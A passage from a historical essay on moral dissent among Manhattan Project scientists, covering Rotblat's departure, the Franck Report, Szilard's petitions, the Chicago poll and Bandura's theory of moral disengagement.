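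Leaving was also easier for him than for most. He answered to Chadwick, not to Oppenheimer, and he had a laboratory to go back to, while some of his colleagues feared that taking a stand would damage their careers. When Sherwin asked what set him apart, Rotblat said that any large group will have someone at the end of the spectrum. He added that he felt a special responsibility because, as far as he knew, he had started the work in England, while others had been recruited. Still, he didn't claim to be immune to the argument, and in 1985 he wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

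### Others who left, and some who never joined

At least two other scientists quit the Manhattan Project, although GBH's *Interview with Joseph Rotblat, 1986* introduces Rotblat as the only one who ever did. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's first associate director, resigned in 1943 after about six weeks, chiefly because of the Army's security rules. Felix Bloch, a Swiss-born physicist, left Los Alamos later that year for radar work. Neither is known to have left because he thought it wrong to build the bomb.

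The Department of Energy makes a narrower claim, that Rotblat was the only scientist who left wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons. This may well be true, but it is hard to check. Until 1985 Rotblat himself would not have counted, since officially he left because of his wife. Anyone else who gave family reasons and never published the real ones would be just as hard to find today. The claim also doesn't cover Chicago, Oak Ridge or Hanford.

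Several physicists refused to take part at all. In *Shadow of the Bomb*, Marnham names Max Born, a German refugee teaching in Edinburgh, and Lise Meitner, who had helped explain fission and was living in Sweden. They had as much reason to fear Hitler as anyone at Los Alamos, so their refusal shows that this fear did not compel everyone to work on the bomb.

Isidor Rabi is a more ambiguous case. Oppenheimer offered to make him associate director at Los Alamos, but Rabi stayed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he helped run the main American radar laboratory. Part of his objection was moral. He had disliked bombing since 1933, when he saw pictures of a Japanese raid on a suburb of Shanghai, and he said that a bomb "falls on the just and the unjust." His wife also didn't want to move. But Lamperti thinks his main reason was probably that he saw radar as a better way than the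 bomb to beat the same enemy. "We could lose it with insufficient radar," Rabi told Oppenheimer, referring to the war. He still visited Los Alamos as a consultant, admitted that his radar work helped to bomb German cities, and accepted the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a way of ending the war quickly.

Born and Meitner, who refused to join, never accepted the case for working on the bomb, so later news about Germany could not change what they did. Rotblat had accepted it, so his departure is evidence of whether people act on the argument when the facts change. He also knew things that people who had stayed away did not, and could in principle have told someone.

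### What the silence cost

Rotblat had worked in the cyclotron group under Robert Wilson, who called a meeting early in 1945 about whether to continue work on the bomb. Wilson did not know that Rotblat had already decided not to. Twenty-five years after the first test, Wilson wrote in a passage Lamperti quotes that among hundreds of scientists "it might have been expected that at least one would have left."

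The order of silence also kept Rotblat from telling his colleagues that Germany had no bomb program, which he would have had to do to explain his decision. According to Norris, Groves was trying to contain that news. If they had known in December, some might have reconsidered earlier, although the German surrender in May changed very little. In March 1945 Groves still knew of nobody who was "flinching." Either he had not heard Rotblat's reasons, or he did not think they counted.

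People outside the project learned nothing. Rotblat himself had lost touch with the work, and the news of Hiroshima shocked him. He campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades afterward and helped found the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, but he did not publish his reasons for leaving Los Alamos until the 1985 article. Mitchell (2023) recalls in *The Physicist Who Quit Los Alamos, on Principle* that he was editing a leading antinuclear magazine when the article appeared and had never heard of Rotblat.

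The Army was only partly responsible for this silence. De Silva's order kept Rotblat's reasons from his colleagues while the bomb was still unfinished, when they might have made a difference. After the war, Rotblat kept them private mostly out of his own reluctance. He said in 1989 that he had felt free to talk about such matters once he was back in England, but that for a long time he had not wanted to.

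## What did the Franck Report and the Szilard petition oppose?

Most of the organized protest inside the Manhattan Project came from the Met Lab in Chicago in June and July 1945. The protesters mainly opposed a surprise atomic attack on Japan and did not ask anyone to stop building the weapon, though journalists and historians have often described their protest as opposition to the bomb itself.

### Why the protest began in Chicago

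With their main technical work done, the Met Lab's staff had time to discuss what would come after the war. In November 1944 a committee under the metallurgist Zay Jeffries sent Arthur Compton a prospectus on "nucleonics," its name for nuclear science and industry. Eilbert (2025), in *Nucleonics*, shows that the committee's members were concerned with the future of their own field as well as world peace. Some resented the Army rules that kept research groups from talking to one another, and some suspected that the project's industrial contractors wanted a postwar monopoly.

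Junior staff discussed the political questions separately. The physicist John Simpson, whom Byers quotes, did not know that Franck and Szilard were already discussing them. To get around the Army's limit on the size of meetings, the younger scientists booked a small room with a large anteroom, and the people supposedly waiting in the anteroom held the discussion there.

Eilbert warns that the surviving records skew the history toward individual conscience. The Chicago scientists donated their own papers, and Alice Kimball Smith, the historian who first told their story, had been an editor of the magazine they founded. The usual account also includes little about Oak Ridge, where dozens of scientists signed similar statements.

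On June 1 the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise on atomic policy, agreed that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Compton briefed the Met Lab the next day, and his briefing prompted the protest. According to OSTI, the Department of Energy's technical information office, he told the scientists what the committee had concluded. Byers thinks he left out the advice to use the bomb immediately. The scientists believed that building the bomb gave them some right to a say in its use, and they formed a committee under James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, to give a second opinion. Franck's committee finished its report on June 11.

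### The argument of the Franck Report

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) began by claiming that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself. Scientists everywhere knew the basic facts of fission, and Soviet physicists had understood their implications by 1940. Cornering the world's uranium would not stop other countries from building a bomb, since a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had some. The committee estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw even. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

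The Franck Report argued that having more bombs than a rival would not make the United States safe. A rival afraid of being "outnumbered and outgunned" might be tempted to strike first. American industry and population were concentrated in a few large cities, and without an international agreement, the only protection the committee could think of was to scatter them across the country.

The committee thought that every great power had reason to want an agreement, and that only a lack of trust prevented one. The first use of the bomb was therefore important, because if the United States secretly built such a weapon and then used it without warning, other governments would hardly believe that it wanted to abolish such weapons. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. After that, the United States might still use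 it on Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. For the longer term, the committee suggested rationing uranium ore or accounting for every pound mined, with inspectors to enforce the rules.

This reasoning reverses the usual rival-threat argument, which takes the rival's plans as given and concerns only who will get the weapon first. Franck's committee thought that those plans would depend partly on what the United States did. One sentence made this point so sharply that Army censors struck it out before the report was published in 1946. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, later deciphered it from the original. The committee feared that unannounced use might lead other nations to "regard us as a nascent Germany," although Wellerstein is not quite sure of the word "nascent." Other countries could then build the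 bomb out of fear of the United States, as the United States had done out of fear of Germany.

The committee also argued that even if an agreement was hopeless and an arms race inevitable, the United States should delay the start of the race, because improved production methods could give it a substantial stockpile in five or six years. Even a demonstration might then be a mistake, since it would confirm to everyone else that the bomb worked. The committee made an exception if Congress would not pay for further work without a demonstration.

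This second argument accepts that the country needs to stay ahead of a rival and assumes that work on the bomb will continue. But Klaus Fuchs was spying for Moscow, which the committee couldn't have known, so keeping quiet would have hidden much less than the Franck Report supposed.

The Franck Report explained that the scientists were reluctant to see the bomb used because fear of Germany had been the reason for building it. It answered the objection that taxpayers would expect a return on their money by noting that the United States had large stocks of poison gas and did not use them.

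### How officials received it

Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), officials falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, and it is unclear whether Stimson ever read the report.

In a covering memo, Compton assured Stimson that the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel would consider the report and respond within days. He objected that if the United States delayed using the bomb, the war would last longer and more people would die. Byers notes that Compton also accused the report of failing to mention this consideration. But the Franck Report did address it, saying that the loss of trust and the horror abroad might outweigh "the saving of American lives," and that preventing an arms race could save more lives later.

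The panel consisted of Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. The Nuclear Museum says one reason for creating it was to appease scientists unhappy about military use of the bomb. On June 16, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, told the government that their fellow scientists disagreed about how the bomb should first be used. The panel could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." But it shared Franck's worry about trust, and recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it. Its members also said they had no special competence in political or military questions.

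After the war, Compton proposed a world police force armed with atomic bombs, and he admired Groves's belief that the United States was the best available means of serving mankind. His colleagues relied on him to pass on their arguments, but he may have done so badly because he thought they were wrong.

### Szilard's two petitions

Szilard had been trying to reach the president since the spring. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to see Szilard, but Roosevelt died on April 12 without opening the letter. Truman's staff sent Szilard to Byrnes, who was unsympathetic. The Franck Report had argued mainly from American interests, and in July Szilard tried a petition to make the moral case.

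The first draft of Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated July 3, called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities." Szilard compared the American bombing of Japanese cities with the German raids on England that Americans had condemned a few years earlier. He closed by asking Truman to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war." Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed this draft.

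Szilard rewrote the petition to win more support. In the version of July 17, he dropped the passages about ruthlessness and warned instead that rival powers might acquire such weapons without any control. He now wrote that the American lead carried an "obligation of restraint." The petitioners asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the government had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. If Japan did refuse, they asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

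Both drafts of Szilard's petition recalled the scientists' earlier fear of an atomic attack on the United States. "Today, with the defeat of Germany, this danger is averted," Szilard wrote in the final version. If the reason to build the bomb was that Germany might build one first, Germany's defeat was a reason to stop the project. The signers concluded only that they were now "impelled" to comment on how the country should use the bomb. They even granted that atomic attacks might be "an effective method of warfare."

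Kirstein (2001) concludes from such passages in *False Dissenters* that the scientists were trying to influence how the United States used the bomb, not whether it did. Compton had claimed that Szilard's first draft called for rejecting the bomb outright and that other scientists forced him to back down. Kirstein replies that both drafts allowed the bomb's use if Japan rejected published terms. He is right about the body of the first draft, but its final request omitted that condition, so Compton's reading had some basis.

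It is also unclear whether the final petition would have stopped the attack on Hiroshima. On July 26 the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, which did not mention the atomic bomb, and the Japanese government did not accept them. Truman could have read the petition and decided that he had met its first condition, although the signers might have answered that the terms were not detailed enough.

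Seventy people signed the final version of Szilard's petition, from the physicist Eugene Wigner to junior chemists, biologists and a technician. Only two of them, Szilard and J. J. Nickson, had served on Franck's seven-man committee. The signers disagreed about tactics. Szilard told Compton that some of them favored using the bomb early, because a delay might make other nations suspect an attempt to hide it.

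Szilard put his own view more strongly in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, which he sent with the first draft to colleagues at other sites. He admitted that the petition might have little chance of changing anything, but he still wanted a large number of scientists to go on record as morally opposed to using the bomb. Many of them, he wrote, thought that individual Germans shared the guilt for Germany's crimes because they had not protested. Szilard did not accept the excuse that protest would have been useless, even though those Germans would have risked their lives or liberty by protesting. He thought the excuse would be weaker coming from American scientists, who risked only the "displeasure" of their superiors.

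In the letter, Szilard answers anyone who keeps quiet because they think speaking up would make no difference. He thought the project's secrecy increased the scientists' responsibility, since the public could not object to something it had never heard of. But he asked them to address the president and did not suggest telling the public.

### The Chicago poll

In July Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, to find out what its scientists thought. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes, from about two thirds of the academic staff outside the Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division, which he did not poll. Each person chose one of five procedures:

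| Procedure | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
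| 4. Withhold military use, but demonstrate the bomb publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

The result depends on what people meant by a "military demonstration in Japan." Some may have imagined an explosion over empty land, and others an attack on a base with few civilians nearby. Kirstein notes that people also used the phrase as a euphemism for bombing a city. JF Ptak Science Books (2008), a bookseller's history blog, adds the first three options to get 87 percent for some military use. Adding the second and third gives 72 percent for a demonstration first. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, added the first and second and later wrote that 61 percent favored using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. Compton said he voted with the majority, for using the bomb "no more drastically than needed to bring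 surrender."

The votes at either end are easier to interpret. Only 23 people wanted the bomb used simply in the most effective way, and 19 opposed any military use in the war. Daniels's list did not include an option to stop work.

Even the date of the poll is uncertain. Daniels's memo, as reprinted, gives "Thursday afternoon, July 18," but July 18, 1945, was a Wednesday. The bookseller's account puts the poll before the first bomb test on July 16. The "18" may be a mistake for "12," since July 12 was a Thursday and came before the test. If so, the scientists voted before anyone knew that the bomb would work.

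### What happened to the petition

The petition failed at Los Alamos. Szilard had asked the physicist Edward Teller to circulate it there, but Teller declined after talking to Oppenheimer. Some historians say that Oppenheimer banned the petition, but Gest, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, thinks he only talked Teller out of circulating it.

Gest, a young chemist at Oak Ridge, signed one of the petitions there and later searched the archives to find out what had happened to it. Eighteen Oak Ridge scientists supported Szilard's first draft but replaced its last paragraph with a call for a convincing warning about the new weapon. Gest and at least 66 others signed a separate statement asking the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it "without restriction." According to one account he cites, the Army then stopped the circulation and a colonel "bawled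 out" Wigner, who had brought Szilard's petition from Chicago.

Other scientists opposed Szilard's petition. The chemist George Parker and a colleague wrote a counterpetition that accused Szilard of endangering the project's security and appealed to people with children fighting in the Pacific. Germany had already been defeated, and Parker now saw Russia as a rival. In a separate letter to Compton, he argued that a victory won with the bomb would help tame the "hard-booted Russian ego."

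Szilard wanted to send his petition straight to the president, but colleagues pressed him to use official channels. On July 19 he gave it to Compton, with the signatures in a sealed envelope that only the president's mail staff were to open. Compton passed the papers to Nichols on July 24, and Nichols sent them to Groves the next day. Nichols recommended forwarding them to Truman "with the proper comments," partly to help keep the scientists' political activity in approved channels. He also told Groves that, taken together, the papers generally supported the existing plans.

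Groves held the petitions until August 1, five days before Hiroshima, and then sent them to Stimson's office, where an assistant put them in a secret file. In 1946 Captain Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, wrote that nobody sent them on to the White House because the proper authorities had already settled the question and the scientists had been able to give their views through the Scientific Panel. That panel had rejected the Franck Report and disclaimed special competence in politics.

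These protests depended on the people they were meant to persuade. Compton oversaw the laboratory, wrote the memo that introduced the Franck Report, sat on the panel that answered it, commissioned the poll and summarized the petition for the Army. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy and a member of the Interim Committee, had better access. He disagreed with the committee's advice to give no warning, and he got an interview with Truman to argue that an invasion would be unnecessary. He didn't change the decision, so the petition might have made no difference even if it had been delivered.

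Meanwhile, Groves was looking for evidence against Szilard. In a letter reproduced in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, he asked Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, what Cherwell and Szilard had discussed in Washington in 1943. If Szilard had revealed secrets, Groves could have accused him of espionage. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness." The petition probably wasn't the only cause of this inquiry, since Groves wrote on the same day as Szilard's covering letter and had long disliked him, according to the Nuclear Museum.

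Officials later compiled lists that marked each of the seventy signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition and its signers' job titles, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. Kirstein describes the lists as part of continuing surveillance but found no evidence of a purge. Many people would have left a wartime laboratory in 1945 and 1946 anyway, so the departure dates are weak evidence of retaliation.

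After the bombings, Szilard told the Army that he intended to declassify the petition himself and publish it. Groves had it reclassified as secret. When Szilard asked why, an officer guessed, in a three-page letter also stamped "Secret," that Groves did not want readers to conclude there had been dissension in the project before the war ended. The petition stayed classified until 1958.

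## Does moral disengagement explain how weapons scientists live with their work?

The scientists who signed Szilard's petition had moral doubts about using the bomb on Japan but kept working for the project that was preparing to use it. The psychologist Albert Bandura of Stanford University developed a well-known theory of how people do harmful things without thinking badly of themselves, a process he called moral disengagement.

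Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, starts from the idea that people mostly regulate their own behavior. They acquire moral standards as they grow up and keep to them to avoid condemning themselves. But this control works only when something activates it, and people have many ways to prevent that, so the same person can apply a standard at home but not at work. Bandura thought soldiers learn to kill this way, by coming to see killing as serving a good purpose while their personalities and moral standards stay the same.

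In moral disengagement theory, people usually justify a harmful act before they commit it. This order fits Rotblat's case better than Cushman's definition of rationalization, in which the act comes first.

### The eight mechanisms

Bandura lists eight mechanisms of disengagement, and three of them change how people see the act itself. Moral justification means presenting harm as service to a worthy cause, as when Feynman joined the bomb project to protect civilization. Euphemistic labeling means giving harm a harmless name. Los Alamos scientists called the bomb "the gadget," though they would have needed a code word for secrecy anyway. A better example may be "military demonstration in Japan," the option that won the most votes in the Chicago poll, since some people used that phrase to mean bombing a city. Advantageous comparison means setting the act beside something worse. Compton did this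 when he objected to the Franck Report, arguing that delaying the bomb would prolong the war and lead to more deaths.

People can also play down their own part. In displacement of responsibility, they treat their actions as an authority's decision. Bandura writes that such people can be very conscientious, because they feel a strong duty to their superiors but no responsibility for the effects of what they do. Rotblat thought most of his colleagues were content to let others decide how to use the bomb. In diffusion of responsibility, people share the work among so many that nobody feels answerable for the result. Bandura writes that once a job becomes routine, people stop thinking about whether it is right and concentrate on doing it efficiently. This describes Los Alamos well after the 1944 reorganization, with its divisions, schedules and progress reports. It doesn't apply to the thousands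 of workers who did not know what they were making, because they had nothing to excuse.

Disregard or distortion of consequences means ignoring, minimizing or disbelieving the harm. Rotblat, who never imagined dropping the bomb, is a mild example. Bandura gives a more blatant one from the arms trade. Terpil, an American dealer who had supplied torture equipment to the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin, said that he had to "blank it off" because he could not have stayed in business if he had kept thinking about the consequences.

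The remaining mechanisms concern the victims. Dehumanization means denying that they are fully human. In Unit 731, the Japanese army's biological weapons program in occupied Manchuria, staff called the prisoners they experimented on "logs." Attribution of blame means believing that circumstances or the victims' provocation drove one to do harm. Frank Oppenheimer seemed to blame circumstances when he said that "the machinery had caught us in its trap," though he may have been describing what happened rather than excusing it.

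Examples like these are suspiciously easy to find. Compton's claim about American lives might have been an excuse or a sincere and correct estimate, and its wording doesn't show which.

### Where the rival-threat argument fits

The rival-threat argument combines several of these mechanisms. It gives the work a worthy purpose, to stop the enemy from having the weapon alone. It makes the scientist's own bomb seem less bad than one in enemy hands. It also shifts responsibility to the enemy, whose program appears to leave no choice, and Bandura would call this attribution of blame. In a secret program, it also displaces responsibility onto officials, because scientists usually can't check what the rival is doing and have to rely on what officials tell them. At Los Alamos, Groves tried to control when the staff learned that Germany had no bomb.

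Bandura described something close to this argument. He wrote that people who defend violence by its results first judge that nonviolent options will not work. They then compare their own actions with the "actual or anticipated threats by one's adversaries" and conclude that they will prevent more suffering than they cause. The Scientific Panel followed this pattern in June 1945, when it ruled out a demonstration and then endorsed military use.

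He considered justification, euphemism and comparison together the most powerful set of mechanisms, because they can make people proud of harmful work as well as free of guilt. This idea is useful for understanding Los Alamos, where most people described fervor and excitement rather than guilt they had to suppress.

Bandura did not think that such arguments were always wrong. In *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in Terrorism*, a chapter that also covers governments' responses to terrorism, Bandura (1990) accepts that people generally consider violence legitimate against a grave threat. He worried about how they decide that a threat is grave. Any such judgment is partly subjective, and a forecast of how a threat will grow is even more so. He also thought that, while a grave threat leads people to choose violent means, people who prefer violent means tend to see the threat as graver. Compton's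 unsupported warning in 1942 about German atomic bombs, which helped him argue for a faster program, may be an example.

This makes the rival-threat argument especially open to misuse. It rests on claims about a hidden program and a future danger, so a scientist who wants to continue can nearly always judge the threat serious enough to justify the work. *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, 2002) calls this sort of weighing of future harms "quite slippery." Critics of the argument can misjudge the threat just as easily, by underestimating it.

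### What the studies measured

Some of the evidence for the theory comes from laboratory experiments. In one that Bandura and two colleagues published in 1975, participants supervised a group of problem solvers and could punish poor performance with what they believed were electric shocks of different strengths. Some participants set the punishment individually and others shared responsibility for it. The experimenters also varied whether they described the problem solvers in humanizing, neutral or animal-like terms. Participants chose stronger shocks when they shared responsibility and when the problem solvers had been described as less than human, and the combination greatly increased the punishment.

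In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were painful shocks, and fewer obeyed fully as the victim's suffering became easier to see and hear. Weapons designers are at the remote end of that scale, because any victims are far away and nobody has yet been hurt when they do their work.

These experiments changed people's circumstances and observed what they did, but did not measure whether the participants were excusing themselves. Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996) set out to measure this in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*. They studied 799 children aged 10 to 15 at four schools near Rome. The children rated their agreement with 32 statements, four for each mechanism, such as "It is alright to fight to protect your friends." The researchers also collected reports of the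 children's behavior from parents, teachers, classmates and the children themselves.

Children who accepted more of the excuses felt less guilt, were less helpful and kind, and were more prone to hostile brooding. All of these were associated with more aggression and delinquency. Justifying harm and vilifying the victims seemed to matter most.

The questionnaire was fairly reliable (0.82, where 1 is perfect), meaning that children who agreed with some statements tended to agree with others. When the researchers looked for groups of statements that went together, they found a single factor rather than eight, and it accounted for 16.2 percent of the variation in the answers. The eight mechanisms may therefore be a good list of the excuses people make without being eight separate psychological processes.

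The team also gathered all the data within several days. They took the results to show that disengagement leads to bad behavior, and their statistical model assumed that it does. The data could also mean that children who get into fights learn to make excuses for fighting.

The study closest to the subject of weapons is by Alfred McAlister, Bandura and Steven Owen, who were surveying a random national sample of Americans in 2001 when the September 11 attacks happened, so they could compare answers from before and after. Moral disengagement rose after the attacks, and so did support for military force. The rise in disengagement statistically accounted for the whole effect of the attacks on that support. Reichert, in *Moral Disengagement and the Support for Military Force*, a review of the research, considers this the most generalizable study of its kind.

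According to the lecture slides *Moral Disengagement*, this comparison avoids a problem with studies of executioners, which is that people who already think the death penalty is justified may be more likely to take the job. Any survey of weapons scientists would have the same problem, because people who object to such work mostly stay out of it.

But the attacks also gave Americans new information about a real threat. Someone who changed their mind after the attacks and decided the country needed to use force may simply have been responding to that information. The survey can't distinguish this from moral disengagement. The researchers counted it as disengagement if a person agreed that military force is justified when it prevents more suffering than it causes. With items like that, it isn't surprising that the score predicts support for military force.

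The same difficulty affects much of the other research. Reichert reviews twelve articles, seven of which McAlister wrote or helped write. In the usual questionnaire, the Peace Test, people say whether force would be acceptable under each of fifteen conditions. Those who score higher are more likely to support particular wars, but this partly means that people who accept force in general also accept it in specific cases. Reichert argues that the research can't establish causes because it relies too heavily on surveys and does too little to rule out other explanations.

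In one experiment in the review, persuasive messages briefly changed people's attitudes to military force. In another, making people more aware of their moral identity tended to cancel the effect of disengagement. If weapons scientists respond the same way, what officials tell them about a rival could affect their willingness to work on weapons. But being persuaded is not in itself a moral failure, since the message may be true.

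None of the twelve articles measured moral disengagement in weapons scientists. They mostly studied students and the general public, who were giving opinions about force, not deciding whether to keep a job. Applying the theory to Los Alamos therefore means interpreting what people said and did. The theory can suggest what to look for, but it can't show how many of the staff were disengaged or whether they were more disengaged than scientists in other fields.

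### When the justification might be right

In *Moral disengagement as psychological construct*, a review of Bandura's last book on the subject, Dahl and Waltzer (2018) argue that many of the people he describes were not morally disengaged. Moral principles often conflict, and a person who breaks one may be following another that seems more important. Someone who lies to save a life hasn't stopped caring about honesty. Dahl and Waltzer doubt that anyone would have risked their self-respect by saying that the Allied landings in France in 1944 were morally justified.

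Dahl and Waltzer also question whether such people feel as untroubled as the theory implies. In their research, participants who decided it was permissible to sacrifice one person to save five often said they felt conflicted. Bandura quotes gun rights advocates and tobacco executives who express little regret, but Dahl and Waltzer point out that people defending themselves in public have good reason to hide their doubts. Weapons scientists often speak in similar conditions, and secrecy rules may prevent them from speaking at all.

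Dahl and Waltzer's deepest objection is that researchers have to decide that an act is wrong before they can call its defenders disengaged. Bandura, for example, thought it harmful for politicians in rich countries to encourage people to have more children, so he treated their arguments as disengagement. Dahl and Waltzer reply that psychology can't settle whether the policy is wrong. They think what Bandura describes could just as well be called "moral misengagement," meaning that people are applying moral principles wrongly.

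Bandura answered that most psychologists who study morality concentrate on reasoning and rarely measure behavior, so they can't explain why people with good principles act badly. He has a point. Nearly all the college students Dahl and Waltzer interviewed thought cheating was generally wrong, and all of them could remember doing it. But about half said they hadn't thought they were doing anything wrong at the time. That could be disengagement or, as Dahl and Waltzer suspect, real confusion about the rules.

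Nuclear weapons are a particularly hard case for Bandura because serious people have defended them on moral grounds. Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, holds that nuclear weapons pose moral problems but that using them is the greater evil. Deterrence requires some prospect of use, so some risk is unavoidable, and he thinks the moral task is to reduce it. The philosopher Gregory Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, examined a defender who threatens retaliation to prevent an unjust attack, even though carrying out the threat could well be wrong. Rotblat's 1939 plan raised the same problem. Agreeing with Nye would probably raise a person's score for moral justification and advantageous comparison, but Nye reached his view by thinking about the moral problems rather than avoiding them.

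People at weapons laboratories discuss these questions too. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, published *Morality and Nuclear Weapons* (Roberts, May and colleagues, 2023), a collection that includes a chapter titled "Are Morality and Nuclear Deterrence Compatible?" Its contributors don't seem to have stopped thinking about morality. But an official volume is also a likely place for an institution to justify its work, and Bandura could say that carefully considered justifications are the most effective.

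So showing that a weapons scientist had a justification, even a convenient one, does not establish moral disengagement. Bandura's questionnaires measure whether people accept an argument, not whether it is correct or affects what they do.

### A test for telling a reason from a rationalization

A better test is what people do when their justification fails. If a scientist says she is building a weapon only because a rival is building one, and then learns that the rival is not, what she does next is evidence of how much the argument mattered to her. Unlike Bandura's scales, this test does not require anyone to decide first whether the work is wrong.

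The test works only under certain conditions. The scientist has to hear the news and believe it, so the test can't be applied to most Los Alamos scientists before the German surrender. She also has to be free to stop. Murray Peshkin, who worked there as a drafted soldier, could not have resigned, so his staying isn't evidence of his reasons. There also has to be evidence of what she believed beforehand, since people can misremember their motives once they know how things turned out.

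Rotblat passed the test, although he also had personal reasons to go home. Feynman failed it, even though the German threat was a real reason for him to join and he never invented another excuse for staying. Failing the test can therefore show that an argument no longer keeps someone at work, but not that it never did.

This is also awkward for Bandura's theory. In his account, people may not condemn themselves either because they have justified what they are doing or because nothing activates their self-condemnation. The theory would therefore fit both scientists who argued for the bomb and scientists who never thought about it. That makes it hard to refute, and it doesn't identify which explanation is right for a particular person.

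One weakness of the test is that a scientist who stays may have found another sincere reason. A physicist who wanted to end the war with Japan, for example, could have carried on after May 1945 without deceiving himself. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 90 percent of people who were rationalizing would stay after the news, and that 60 percent of people with a sincere reason would also stay because they had another one. Staying would then be only one and a half times as likely among the rationalizers (90 divided by 60), while leaving would be four times as likely among the sincere (40 divided by 10). Whenever people have other good reasons to stay, we can learn more about their motives from a departure than from a decision to remain.

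The number of resignations across a whole laboratory can still be informative. If 40 percent of the sincere scientists would have left, dozens should have resigned from a staff of hundreds, but almost nobody did. Either few of them were working mainly because of Germany by then, or nearly all of them had another reason strong enough to keep them there.

A replacement reason is also more believable if the scientist already held it before the old one failed. The war with Japan does well by this standard because it began long before Germany's defeat. It also matters whether the new reason supports everything the scientist goes on to do. The argument that persuaded people at Robert Wilson's meeting supported demonstrating the bomb but not dropping it on a city. A new reason can also fail, as that one did when delegates signed the United Nations Charter before the first test. One change of reasons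 is easy to explain, but a second makes it more likely that something else was keeping the scientist at work.

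## Was the rival or the science the real motive?

Edward Teller, a Hungarian refugee physicist at Los Alamos, wrote to Szilard in July 1945 to explain why he would not circulate the petition there. *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (Teller, 1945) also gives his reasons for working on the bomb. He said he had no hope of clearing his conscience, because the work was so terrible that no amount of protest would save the scientists' souls. "I worked because the problems interested me," he wrote, and he would have found it a great restraint not to go ahead. He added that a sense of duty could keep him out of such work but could not have brought him into it against his inclinations.

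Teller didn't mention Germany or any other rival. He said he would quit if Szilard convinced him that the moral objections were valid, but he saw no chance of outlawing any one weapon. He thought the only hope was to show everyone that the next war would be fatal, and for this "actual combat use might even be the best thing." He said scientists weren't entitled to a voice in how the country used the bomb just because they happened to have built it, and that the people as a whole should decide once they knew the facts.

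Teller's letter is better evidence than most because he wrote it before Hiroshima, to someone who would readily have accepted fear of Hitler as an explanation. But Germany had already surrendered, so the letter may be a better guide to why he kept working that summer than to why he joined. He had also talked to Oppenheimer, who may have given him the argument that scientists should leave the decision to others.

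### "Technically so sweet"

The colleagues who stayed most often told Rotblat that they did so out of curiosity. In a November 1945 speech, excerpted in Los Alamos National Laboratory's magazine in 1983, Oppenheimer made that curiosity sound almost involuntary, calling the work "an organic necessity" and saying that a scientist cannot stop such a thing.

Oppenheimer's best-known remark on the subject concerns the hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon that gets energy from fusing light nuclei. In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of government advisers under Oppenheimer opposed a crash program to build one. At the 1954 hearing on his security clearance, the chairman, Gordon Gray, suggested that Oppenheimer's concern had grown as the weapon became more practicable. Oppenheimer called this "the opposite of true" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*,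 Polenberg, 2002). He said the 1949 design was "a tortured thing," so people could argue that the country shouldn't want the bomb even if it could have it. The 1951 program was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that," and only the question of what to do with the weapon remained. Elsewhere in his testimony, he said the same had been true of the atomic bomb. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, later borrowed the "technically sweet" phrase to explain his own work on AI.

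Taken literally, Oppenheimer's remark means that an elegant design settled whether to build the weapon, though elegance has no obvious bearing on whether it should exist. A more charitable reading is that Soviet physicists might also find a design that worked, whereas in 1949 he had doubted that the earlier version could reach a target "except by ox cart." He also had a reason to play down his moral objections, since his accusers said he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb. In the same testimony, he recalled hoping in 1949 that the country would come to rely less on atomic weapons.

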